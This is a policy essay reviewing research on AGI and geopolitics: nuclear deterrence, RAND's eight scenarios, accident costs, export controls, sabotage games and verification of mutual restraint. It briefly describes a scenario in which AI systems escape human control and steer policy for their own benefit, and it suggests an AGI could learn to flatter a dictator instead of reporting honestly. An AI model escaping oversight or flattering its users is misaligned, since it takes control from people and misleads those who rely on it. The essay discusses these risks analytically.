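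*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains how AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Better intelligence analysis might reveal the positions of warheads, missiles and submarines. Autonomous weapons might then destroy them, or the command systems that control them, before the victim could respond. A general AI system could do some of this work directly or help engineers build specialised military AI. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but this doesn't prevent either country from using AI to look for the other's weapons.

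Some scholars thought that nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to attack even without AGI. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's argument that more accurate weapons and greater transparency are making nuclear forces less likely to survive an attack. It also discusses whether networks of underwater, surface and flying drones could put missile submarines at risk. Submarines are usually the safest part of an arsenal because they can hide in a vast area of ocean. Drones that followed each submarine from its port would not need to search that area.

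However, an attacker must find almost every launcher at once. The following table uses invented numbers and assumes 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and an independent chance of destroying each launcher. The last column adds a missile defence that stops 90 per cent of the surviving warheads.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that at least one warhead gets through the defence |
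|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 95% | 5 | 99% | 39% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would still face a 63 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation without a missile defence. With the defence, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. A good search system and a good defence are therefore much more dangerous together than either alone, although few governments would accept even a 10 per cent chance of losing a city.

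The assumption of independence is crucial. If an attacker relied on one hidden flaw in the command system to disable all 100 launchers, the attack might succeed completely, but if the method failed, all 100 could survive. If the method has a 95 per cent chance of success, the attacker faces a 5 per cent risk of retaliation by the entire arsenal, which is a very different danger from a few surviving warheads. Nobody could test the method in full without starting the war.

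In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not remove mutual nuclear vulnerability. He thinks it will provide neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared opponent nor a perfect defence, because the task is too complex, realistic testing is impossible, and the defender has many countermeasures. The defender can use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect critical systems from outside networks and develop other means of delivery. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* likewise identifies the main hurdles as tracking all of a country's mobile systems, and doing so reliably and in time.

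Fearon's argument is strongest for a large arsenal with several kinds of launcher, because an attacker would need a separate way to defeat each kind, and weaker for a small arsenal at a few known bases. The argument also depends on the follower noticing new threats early enough to respond, which could be difficult if the leader's military technology changed several times in a decade.

Economic power also affects the contest between hiding and finding. Suppose the leader has 25 times the follower's total GDP, and both spend the same share of GDP on this contest. The follower can then keep up only if each dollar it spends on countermeasures costs the leader more than 25 dollars to overcome. Decoys and random movement may well be that cheap in some settings. But nobody knows what the cost ratio would be after AGI, and it could matter more than the GDP gap.

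### What a poorer nuclear state could still prevent

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the value that a first strike must offer before an attacker prefers it to waiting:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is what the attacker loses by striking, even if the strike succeeds. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the chance of complete success is 37 per cent, as in the 99 per cent row of the table without a missile defence, the prize must be worth about 176, far more than the damage from a nuclear war. With a missile defence and a 90 per cent chance of success, the required prize falls to about 12.

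The paper contrasts this nuclear standoff with a race to AGI, in which it assumes that the winner dominates in every domain and the loser has no credible second strike. Whether the loser would lose its ability to retaliate is disputed. If it still has submarines that can strike back, the winner has to account for D before trying to dominate it by force, however large the winner's lead in AI.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear state far poorer than the leader could still deter an invasion if it could deliver enough warheads to make an attack unacceptable. American income per head is more than 40 times North Korea's, which South Korean estimates put below $2,000 a year, yet invading North Korea would risk nuclear war. North Korea is an imperfect comparison because it can also threaten Seoul with conventional weapons and has had Chinese support.

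Such a deterrent leaves many of a state's interests unprotected. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent its own destruction, but hardly to keep an export market or stop an ally from changing sides. The leading state could still attract the poorer state's partners, set the terms of trade and technology, and outbid it for influence abroad. A decisive economic advantage might therefore produce great political power without the complete domination in Bostrom's definition.

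If AGI did make a disarming strike reliable, the poorer state would lose this protection, and its leaders might have to accept demands they could previously refuse. They could try to avoid this by building more weapons, dispersing them or preparing to launch at the first warning of an attack. Launching on warning would make the arsenal harder to destroy, but a false alarm could then start a war.

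A state might take these steps even if Fearon were right about the technology. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and both he and Miles Brundage warn that fear of losing a deterrent could lead a state to attack first. Fearon worries more about power shifting to individuals and small groups, which he expects AGI to help develop biological, chemical and radiological weapons and spread subversion on a large scale. A nuclear arsenal offers little protection against attackers who have no territory to threaten, so a rich state that leads in AGI could be safe from invasion by rivals and still become less secure.

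## Who controls AGI development: RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues sort their eight written scenarios by how centralised AGI development is, and conclude that this is perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development. If only a few governments and companies can afford to build AGI, they will decide who uses it. If it turns out to be cheap, or if someone steals or publishes a finished model, thousands of people could run it. AGI would shift power to individuals and small groups only if they had access to it.

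### Twenty-six interviews and eight futures

Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a method RAND published in 1993. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption failing. For example, a plan to keep AGI under American control might assume that export controls on chips work, and a Chinese factory making chips as good as Nvidia's would be a signpost.

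All eight scenarios assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. Pavel and colleagues chose them for the size of their impact rather than their probability. They drafted a first set from the existing literature, then discussed it in confidential interviews of about an hour each with 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including some former policymakers. They based the final eight on those interviews and further reading.

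| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: many countries build AGI, but America and its allies adopt it faster and restrict rivals' access to chips | 5. The New '90s: the US government and American companies control the best AGI |
| America's adversaries gain power | 2. Cold War 2: China reaches rough parity with the United States | 6. Authoritarian Advantage: AGI suits central control, and China gains influence while America copes with unemployment and unrest |
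| Both lose power | 3. The Wild Frontier: AGI spreads to companies, criminals and political groups | 7. The AGI Coup: AI systems escape human control and shape policy for their own benefit |
| AGI development halts | 4. The Corked Bottle: after a serious accident, a treaty restricts AGI | 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing: China fears permanent inferiority and considers force |

Some scenarios fit their cells only loosely. In The Corked Bottle, the United States and China both evade the treaty and keep funding AGI research, so development slows but doesn't stop. The AGI Coup is in the column for a single leader, although several companies race to build the systems that take over. The description of Mushroom Cloud Computing ends with a possible Chinese threat to Taiwan, before AI development halts.

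### A government monopoly and a free-for-all

The New '90s scenario assumes that AI finds security flaws in software much more easily than it repairs them. Wide access to AI would help attackers more than defenders, so the US government takes direct control of AI development, in close partnership with American companies. They produce advanced chips on a large scale and build the data centres to hold them. Foreign developers fall more than a year behind in creating AGI and several years behind in using it, perhaps because export controls limit their hardware or because tight security prevents theft. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing. The US economy grows, the armed forces benefit, and Washington decides which other countries get access to it.

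This version of America depends far less on other countries than the real one, which gets almost all its leading AI chips from Taiwan. The scenario also requires AGI that does what its owners want and a public that still accepts its government's authority. The new data centres let both small and large companies develop AGI, which seems at odds with the government's decision against spreading the technology widely.

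The Wild Frontier scenario assumes that AGI is cheap and easy to build. Export controls fail, new producers learn to make advanced chips, and powerful models spread through open release or theft. Governments, companies and political groups all adapt AGI to their own purposes. The more reckless train superintelligent systems without adequate safeguards and assign AI to tasks too complicated for people to check. Some systems malfunction and damage critical infrastructure. Governments then face cyberattacks, sudden job losses and hostile states at once, and run short of resources.

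Sytsma's two-economy model could not show this outcome, because the ratio of American to Chinese power would stay the same if both countries lost a third of their power to companies and armed groups.

### Does centralisation decide the result?

Pavel and colleagues made centralisation an axis because their interviewees regularly named it as important and because governments can influence it, for instance by controlling chip exports or funding a few developers instead of many. Many interviewees thought a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern, and that a world with many would put AGI into untrustworthy hands.

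RAND's grid of eight scenarios can't confirm that centralisation matters, because it pairs each of two degrees of centralisation exactly once with each of four outcomes: the United States gains power, China gains power, both lose power, or AGI development halts. Within the grid, knowing how centralised development is therefore doesn't help predict the outcome. An irrelevant factor would show the same even spread if the researchers arranged it this way.

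Comparing scenarios with the same degree of centralisation is more informative. Many actors build AGI in both the first and the third. America does well in the first because defences keep pace with attacks and allied controls on chips work, and badly in the third because AGI is cheap and the controls fail. A few developers hold the technology in both The New '90s and The AGI Coup, and the results differ mainly because the systems obey people in The New '90s but not in The AGI Coup. The outcomes therefore depend heavily on the cost of building AGI, the balance between attack and defence, and the reliability of the systems.

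The interviews are somewhat better evidence. Pavel and colleagues publish their questions, which show that the first set of scenarios was about whether governance succeeds or fails, so the later focus on centralisation wasn't simply carried over from the start. However, the first set already included a single dominant AGI power and an anarchy of non-state groups. The interviewers also asked what would happen if private companies led AI development with little government influence, or if the US government took it over. These questions would draw interviewees' attention to who controls AGI, whatever they had in mind beforehand.

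The claim is therefore a reasonable expert judgement, which the scenarios illustrate but do not test. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began its own scenarios by listing 25 parameters that could shape how AI develops. With a similar list from RAND, readers could have seen why it chose centralisation as an axis over, say, the cost of training.

Pavel and colleagues also acknowledge that the two axes affect each other. For example, cheaper training makes it harder for one country to dominate, and geopolitical decisions such as export controls can concentrate development.

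### The same future sorted by other assumptions

Sullivan and Feldman (2026) also arrive at eight futures in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, but they use three different questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or hit limits for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate. Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government.

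| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What follows for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | An arms race, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | A lead with no close rival, and time to make systems safe |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Rapid proliferation, so defence and resilience matter most |
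| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief lead that others can soon erase |
| 5 | Limited | Hard | Racing | A long innovation race with lower stakes |
| 6 | Limited | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead |
| 7 | Limited | Easy | Racing | A race to spread American systems abroad |
| 8 | Limited | Easy | Not racing | A contest over deployment, like the one over 5G |

RAND treats centralisation as one cause of the outcome, but in Sullivan and Feldman's grid it's partly a choice that depends on the other conditions. In World 1, Washington would have to choose between one national project, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which might succeed sooner. In World 3, a single national champion offers little security because rivals would quickly copy whatever it built. If they are right, the choice to centralise depends first on how easily rivals can copy the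 technology, and a government that ignored this could give up competition without gaining secrecy.

Sullivan and Feldman's first two questions also correspond closely to the term λx in Sytsma's equations, which combines self-reinforcing progress with imitation by the follower. They treat a lead that reinforces itself until nobody can catch up as the extreme case of World 1 and choose not to assume it, while Sytsma built a self-reinforcing lead into most of his runs.

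Sytsma leaves out the third question, because his follower never chooses a strategy. But this question isn't independent of the other two. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if America reached superintelligence, which would turn World 2 into World 1. Suppose a policymaker gives superintelligence a 40 per cent chance and hard catch-up a 50 per cent chance. If China is equally likely to race or not, Worlds 1 and 2 each have a 10 per cent chance. If the approach of superintelligence raises the chance of a Chinese race to 90 per cent, World 1 rises to 18 per cent and World 2 falls to 2 per cent, so a strategy designed for the calmer World 2 would be very unlikely to be useful.

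Sullivan and Feldman recommend choosing the most likely world as a base case, then checking each policy against the most dangerous worlds. This is hard for export controls because their effect depends on how China copies American advances. Chip controls achieve almost nothing if China can copy them because it makes good chips of its own, but can still delay China if it copies through theft or distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one).

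Their grid has no axis for whether superintelligence is safe, although they suggest adding one if superintelligence comes within reach. RAND's grid handles this better because it includes loss of control as a separate scenario, The AGI Coup.

### Companies, loyal machines and unrest

Pavel and colleagues' report ends with a list of factors, three of which concern a country's internal affairs: its relations with AI companies, its ability to make AGI reliable, and its ability to absorb social disruption.

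American companies control most of the technology that the US government hopes to lead with. Sullivan and Feldman point out that Washington doesn't own the leading laboratories or set their production targets. Many of these laboratories put spending on the pursuit of superintelligence ahead of safe or wide deployment, and some would prefer to build their largest data centres abroad, where energy is cheaper and rules are looser. The government can use these companies' lead only with their cooperation, even though economic statistics count it as American.

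Pavel and colleagues report that the experts RAND interviewed thought neither states nor companies could govern AGI alone. Several proposed a partnership between the two, but they disagreed about whether rivals of the United States should take part. In Foreign Affairs, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Tantum Collins go further and call for a "grand bargain" between technology companies and the US government. They warn that the American way of developing AI is reaching limits that could erode or even end the country's dominance.

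In the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, AGI gives a dictator better advice than his officials do. They tell him what he wants to hear, so he makes decisions on bad information. Pavel and colleagues assume that the AGI would be loyal and truthful. That is a strong assumption, because an AI system that learned from officials' approval might flatter its users as much as any subordinate does, and a leader who punished unwelcome reports could easily train it to stop being honest.

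The same scenario assumes that authoritarian governments handle disruption better. China replaces low-skilled workers with machines and watches for dissent, while the United States suffers disinformation, high unemployment and civil unrest. Washington then turns to protectionism, which raises costs and strains its alliances, and it has less money and attention for the rest of the world. Pavel and colleagues offer some evidence that AI strengthens surveillance, but much less that surveillance can keep millions of displaced workers productive or content. Almost all their interviewees feared that society would not be resilient enough even if AGI were aligned, meaning it reliably pursued the goals people gave it. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* likewise warns that many people underestimate how strongly societies may resist such changes.

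### What is left after the accidents

Before RAND published its eight scenarios, several of the same researchers had argued in *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2023) that domestic governance is a source of power, and that nations could rise or fall depending on how they harness and manage AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) turns this into an argument about costs and benefits.

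Jackson draws on earlier RAND work that describes countries as competing in five races at once. They compete to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the international market for AI systems, and to apply AI in their armed forces and intelligence services. The fifth task is to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. He argues that winning the race to develop AGI brings benefits over many years instead of a single prize, along with continuing harms from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

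Jackson, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, expects accidents to be normal. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways with little slack between them, because nobody can foresee every combination of failures. AI agents make such systems faster. If an agent orders supplies for a whole hospital network within seconds, staff may have no time to notice a mistake before every hospital has acted on it.

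He describes four possible worlds. In the mildest, AI accidents are small and rare compared with the benefits. In the next, accidents cost enough to leave only a small net benefit. In the third, the costs slightly exceed the benefits, and in the worst, the costs are close to catastrophic. He shows how, in the middle two worlds, a country that lost the race to advanced AI could still overtake the winner if its accidents cost 5 per cent less.

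His illustration has no units, but the time this takes follows from his assumptions. Let B be the yearly benefit of AI, which is the same for both countries, C the winner's yearly cost and c the runner-up's. If the runner-up adopts AI some years after the winner, then

Years until the runner-up is ahead = delay × (B − c) / (C − c)

The table applies this formula to a delay of two years. The numbers are an addition to Jackson's paper.

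| Winner's costs as a share of benefits | Runner-up's costs 5% lower | Runner-up's costs 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 362 years | 92 years |
| 50% | 42 years | 12 years |
| 80% | 12 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 6.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 96% | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |

A 5 per cent advantage is valuable only when accidents consume most of the benefit. If they consume a tenth, the winner's two-year head start keeps it ahead for centuries. Jackson says that AI incidents so far have been relatively modest and have mostly hurt the people or organisations that caused them, which is closer to the top of the table than the bottom. But he also cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of companies using AI used agents at least moderately, while only one in five had mature rules for governing them. Accidents could therefore consume more of the benefit as companies give agents more to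 do.

The illustration also assumes that benefits add up over time without compounding. If a country reinvests them, its early gains produce further gains. Suppose accidents consume 80 per cent of the winner's benefits and 5 per cent less, or 76 per cent, of the runner-up's, which leaves the winner 20 units a year and the runner-up 24. If both countries earn more than about 9.5 per cent a year on what they reinvest, the runner-up never overtakes, because the winner's two extra years of growth outweigh the runner-up's advantage in safety. Jackson's and Sytsma's arguments thus conflict over whether an AI lead compounds. When gains compound quickly, careful management matters mostly for avoiding a disaster large enough to stop the growth.

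Jackson's runner-up also has the advantage of not having to repay the cost of developing advanced AI first, and it can learn from the winner's mistakes. But he expects large accidents to spread across borders. A country that adopted AI late would then suffer from the leader's accidents without any benefits to offset them, a harm that his illustration leaves out.

### Do safety rules cost a country its lead?

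A safety problem can slow the leading developer even when no law requires a pause. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its foreign rival, AI software improves at the log rate of 1.4 a year used earlier, and a fault makes the leader stop training new models for three months. Its technology lead halves to three months, and its software goes from twice as good as the rival's to 1.4 times as good. Customers can keep using the existing models, so the country's income hardly changes at first. If the developer ignored the fault and an accident forced customers to switch those models off for three months, the country would also lose output, and its lead in deployment would shrink. Governments that see safety only as something that slows training overlook this second risk.

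Those who fear that regulation will make America lose its lead can find some support in this literature. In Authoritarian Advantage, privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation slow the adoption of AGI in democracies. In The AGI Coup, Pavel and colleagues describe a market in which more careful companies fall behind their competitors. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps even argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the rivals more stable.

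Sytsma estimates that if a country gave up autonomous AI agents until 2045 and used AI only as a tool, the policy would need to bring benefits outside his model, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the country's annual GDP. By a simple expected-value calculation, a policy that removed a 10 per cent chance of disaster would be worthwhile only if the disaster cost 12 to 28 years' GDP. A rule that delayed agents by a few months would cost much less. The cost would also depend on where the rule applied. The growth advantage from agents reaches 25 percentage points or more by 2045 only in economies where they make up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce, so keeping them out of laboratories could cost far more than keeping them out of power stations.

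Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that risk management can slow deployment and limit experiments, but regard it as a source of stability and legitimacy. In RAND's first scenario, rules speed up adoption because American and European regulators agree on a common approach, which lets companies deploy AGI rapidly in both markets while rivals lack access. Frelinger and Mueller, who do not choose between racing and slowing down, advise the United States to prioritize avoiding a strategic disaster, whatever the pace of AI progress, and to build the resilience this requires.

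According to Jackson, national strategies mostly don't treat safety as a way to compete. Under the American AI Action Plan of 2025, advantage is supposed to come from rapid development and deployment. China's latest five-year plan and its policy for spreading AI through the economy both include systems for monitoring risk, but don't present them as a source of national strength. The European Union puts much more emphasis on safety, but doesn't link it to Europe's position relative to other powers.

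The two sides often have different rules in mind. A ban on agents reduces their use, while a testing requirement delays it and may prevent a longer interruption. Suppose a test delays the use of agents in a country's electricity grid by two months, and a major blackout would lead the public to reject them for five years. If each month of use is equally valuable, the test is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of such a blackout by more than 3.3 percentage points. A country that ran the test while its rivals skipped it would be behind them for those two months, but well ahead of any rival that had the blackout.

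## Denial, sabotage and mutual restraint in the models

A government that fears falling behind in AI can try to slow its rival down by denying it hardware and markets or sabotaging its data centres. Two rivals can also agree to hold back. Sytsma tests denial in his two-economy model, where the leader never responds, while in game-theoretic models both sides choose their actions.

### Restrictions on a leader that is already five times richer

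Sytsma takes the runs in which the leader reaches 100 times the follower's income per head, about half of his simulations. From the moment the leader first becomes five times richer until year 20, he changes some of the model's coefficients to represent a policy by the follower. He then checks whether the leader still reaches the hundred-fold gap.

He compares two policies. "Full-stack denial" represents tight controls on advanced computing hardware, combined with restrictions that stop the leader from using its income to get more such hardware. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through shared technical standards, procurement rules and lists of trusted vendors. The table gives the medium version of each policy, with the strong version in brackets. The weak version makes half the medium changes.

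| Coefficient | Full-stack denial | Ecosystem containment |
|---|---|---|
| β, learning from use | −20% (−30%) | −10% (−15%) |
| ρ, effect of better technology on use | No change | −20% (−30%) |
| μ, effect of income on hardware | −20% (−30%) | No change |
| τ, effect of a hardware shortage on use | +40% (+60%) | No change |
| λx, technology gap's effect on itself | −0.04 (−0.06) | No change |
| λz, decay of the deployment gap | No change | −0.02 (−0.03) |
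| λh, decay of the hardware gap | −0.02 (−0.03) | No change |

The results depend heavily on whether progress is self-reinforcing, meaning that λx is positive.

| Hundred-fold gaps prevented by year 20 | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing progress, denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Self-reinforcing progress, containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No self-reinforcing progress, denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
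| No self-reinforcing progress, containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Containment does badly even in the second group because of how the model treats hardware. In nearly all of those runs, the leader pulls away through the reinvestment loop. Containment changes ρ, λz and β, but only β affects the condition for that loop, and the policy changes β only a little.

Denial does badly in the first group partly because Sytsma assumes it has little effect on λx. His positive values of λx run up to 0.50, and strong denial subtracts 0.06. If λx is 0.25 and no other loop operates, the leader goes from 5 to 100 times the follower's income in 4.2 years. With strong denial λx falls to 0.19, and the same rise takes 5.5 years. The experiment therefore shows that a policy with a small effect on self-reinforcement can't stop it. It doesn't show how large an effect real controls would have. (This example and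 the next one apply his coefficients to cases he does not report.)

The 92.8 per cent figure should also be read with care, because preventing a hundred-fold gap by year 20 is easier than making the gap shrink. In one economy where hardware is the binding constraint (λx at −0.05, λh at −0.15, β at 0.7 and μ at 0.08), the leader takes about 6 years to go from 5 to 100 times the follower's income. Strong denial stretches this to more than 21 years, so the run counts as a success although the economies are still diverging. In other runs the policy turns divergence into convergence. But runs without self-reinforcing progress typically take about 14.5 years to reach a hundred-fold gap, so a delay of 6 years pushes many of them past the end of the simulation. The faster, self-reinforcing runs would need a much longer delay.

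The second group is also small: Sytsma's breakdown by cause lists 82 runs, though his percentages fit 83. With so few runs, chance alone leaves the 92.8 per cent uncertain between roughly 85 and 97 per cent. The difference from 11.5 per cent is far too large to be chance, but these runs make up only 2 per cent of his simulations and use an unusual combination of inputs.

### Why early action helps, and who is restricting whom

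When Sytsma varies how early the follower begins strong denial, the policy prevents about a quarter of the hundred-fold gaps in runs with self-reinforcing progress if the follower acts early, and the share falls quickly as the follower waits. He says this is because feedback is not yet at full strength while the gap is small, but that doesn't fit his equations, whose coefficients are the same at every size of gap. A simpler explanation is that a policy that slows growth has more effect the longer it operates. In the example with λx at 0.25, strong denial delays the hundred-fold gap by 2.4 years if it starts when the leader is twice as rich, 1.3 years at five times as rich, and half a year at twenty times.

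Sytsma goes further and concludes that acting early works better than acting more strongly later, whatever drives the gap. This is less convincing for runs without self-reinforcing progress. In those runs, switching from weak to strong denial without changing the starting point triples the share of gaps prevented, and strong denial succeeds about as often at any of the early starting points.

A real government would also have to act without knowing whether the leader's advantage would grow or fade. The experiment includes only runs that end in a hundred-fold gap, so it omits any losses from restricting a leader whose advantage would have faded anyway. It also assumes that the follower loses nothing by adopting the policies and that the leader does not retaliate. The five-fold trigger would be hard to use in practice. The model starts from equal incomes, but American income per head at market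 exchange rates is already more than five times China's, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

The biggest obstacle to applying the results is that, in the experiment, the follower restricts the leader. With American export controls on chips, the country that leads in AI restricts its main rival. A closer match would be China withholding raw materials that American suppliers need. In the model, a leader's controls would slow the follower's hardware catch-up and so make λh less negative. In one of Sytsma's examples, the stable-gap economy with binding hardware, the hardware gap would close by 15 per cent a year without controls. If controls cut this rate below about 11.7 per cent, the leader's advantage would start to grow. The experiment is therefore no evidence that American controls prevent extreme dominance, and in the same model they could help to produce it.

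### Mutual sabotage in Root's games

Root lets both states act. In his opening one-shot game, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each state sabotages the other.

The following example uses invented numbers, not Root's, to show how this can happen. Each government's payoff is its own growth rate plus the difference between that rate and its rival's, so it cares equally about getting richer and getting ahead.

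| United States | China | Growth (US, China) | Payoff (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 6%, 6% | 6, 6 |
| Cooperates | Sabotages | 1%, 5% | −3, 9 |
| Sabotages | Cooperates | 5%, 1% | 9, −3 |
| Sabotages | Sabotages | 2%, 2% | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 9 from sabotage and 6 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and −3 from cooperation. Sabotage is therefore better for the United States in both cases. The same is true for China, so both countries sabotage and each gets 2.

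Concern for relative power is the only reason mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in this example. A government that cared only about its own growth would get 6 by cooperating with a cooperative rival and 5 by sabotaging it, so mutual cooperation would also be an equilibrium. It stops being one here when a government would give up more than a quarter of a percentage point of its own growth to gain one point of relative growth.

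Root then adds the possibility that an AGI breakthrough produces a wonder weapon, which makes the competition worse. Sabotage becomes the better choice even for governments that care only about their own growth. For example, suppose each state has a 10 per cent chance of getting a weapon worth 20 to its owner and −20 to its rival, and sabotage removes the victim's chance. If both cooperate, the expected gain and loss cancel out and each still expects 6. A state that sabotages a cooperative rival keeps its own chance and removes the threat, so it expects 5 + 2, or 7.

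His next extension, repeated play, also increases the pressure to compete. Repetition usually helps players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. But this threat weakens if the victim enters the next round too damaged to retaliate, or if the players expect the game to end soon. Both conditions could hold in an AI race.

The option of a preemptive strike adds to the instability, because a state that fears an attack can then have reason to strike first, even if neither side wants to fight. Suppose a state loses 50 if its rival strikes first, 20 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if both wait. Striking first is the better choice if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40 per cent. Its preparations may convince the rival that an attack is coming, which makes the rival more likely to strike first.

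Only the last extension favours cooperation. In it, Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. The invented table above could represent such risks if each state that chose sabotage added some chance of a disaster that lowered both states' payoffs by 100.

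| Added chance of disaster per saboteur | What each state should do |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Sabotage, whatever the rival does |
| 3% to 5% | Match whatever the rival does |
| Above 5% | Cooperate, whatever the rival does |

If the danger accumulates slowly, the states might reach the last row only after taking years of risk that they could have avoided.

The middle row describes a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather cooperate but won't do so alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence has this structure. States might race because they expect superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage. But if it does, a race also greatly increases the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the systems, and damage to liberal democracy at home. On this account, a state would race only if it expected its rival to race,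 and verification could remove that expectation. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, likewise finds that racing is not always the best strategy and that a moratorium can serve a country's own interests. It answers the common objection, made for instance by a writer at the American Enterprise Institute in 2025, that a pause would give China an enormous advantage.

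These disagreements are mostly about payoffs. The more a first mover would gain and the smaller the shared risks, the stronger the objection and the weaker the case for a moratorium.

### When a promise to hold back can survive

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), which Sytsma wrote with Alvin Moon, examines what would let two rivals keep an agreement when neither can directly see whether the other is complying. In the model, each state first decides how much more oversight to impose on its own AI industry than it wants for domestic reasons. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

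Domestic oversight comes first because a government can't prove to a rival that it is keeping an agreement unless it knows what is happening in its own territory. Suppose a government promises that nobody in its territory will train a model above a certain size, but has no register of who owns advanced chips. A company could break the promise without the government finding out, and the rival couldn't tell this from deliberate cheating. RAND therefore treats registers of computing hardware, licences, facility audits and incident reports as part of a country's security as well as its regulation.

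The second stage follows the logic of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The following example, which is not RAND's, uses the payoffs from the dilemma at the start of this subject. Each state gets R = 3 a year if both hold back, P = 2 if both race, and T = 4 if it races while its rival holds back. The chance that AGI has still not arrived a year later is c. If AGI arrives, the payoffs stop. If one state catches the other cheating, both race from the following year on.

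A state that always complies expects

R + cR + c²R + … = R / (1 − c)

If its rival is certain to notice, a state that cheats gets T once and P from then on:

T + cP / (1 − c)

Complying is at least as good when

c ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is one half, so restraint can last only while the chance of AGI arriving within the year is 50 per cent or less.

Detection is rarely certain. If the rival catches a cheater with probability d each year, and the cheater carries on until then, the condition becomes

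d ≥ [(T − R) / (R − P)] × [(1 − c) / c]

The first bracket, the yearly gain from cheating divided by the yearly loss from being punished, equals 1 here. The second bracket grows as AGI gets closer.

| Chance that AGI arrives within a year | Yearly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% |
| Above 50% | No level is enough |

Punishment deters cheating less as AGI approaches. A government that cheats gains at once, and its punishment is to lose the remaining years of mutual restraint, of which few are left. This effect depends on when the two governments expect AGI, so if both wrongly believed it was a year away, an agreement could collapse long before the technology arrived.

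Fear of catastrophe makes cheating somewhat less attractive. If each year of secret racing carried a 1 per cent risk of a disaster in which the cheater lost 60, the yearly gain from cheating would fall from 1 to 0.4. When AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving within the year, this would lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 25 to 10 per cent. But RAND points out that this fear does little to deter cheating that affects only who reaches AGI first. A government that believes its own secret project is safe would still be tempted to cheat.

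For the final period, RAND recommends instruments that tie a state's position after AGI to its behaviour beforehand. In the example, if AGI is certain to arrive within the year and a cheater has a 50 per cent chance of being found out, the threatened penalty must be worth at least 2 to offset a gain of 1. Collecting the penalty is the harder problem, because a state that cheated its way to a large lead could ignore the threat. Securing something in advance, such as money held by a third country, would help. RAND wants governments to develop these instruments early, while ordinary punishment can still back them up.

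An agreement can also fail in the first stage, before either state can cheat. Suppose building oversight lowers each state's payoff by 2, and mutual restraint raises it by 10, but only if both have built oversight. A state should build it if it thinks its rival is at least 20 per cent likely to do the same. If oversight lowers the payoff by 6, for example because audits might expose military secrets, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. Two states could then both prefer verified restraint and still not achieve it. Restraint depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome, so RAND suggests that a state consider taking on part of its rival's burden through technical assistance or a shared monitoring platform.

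### What inspectors could see

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* looks at how much verification governments would accept in practice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each side could also use them to spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the type that most needed inspection.

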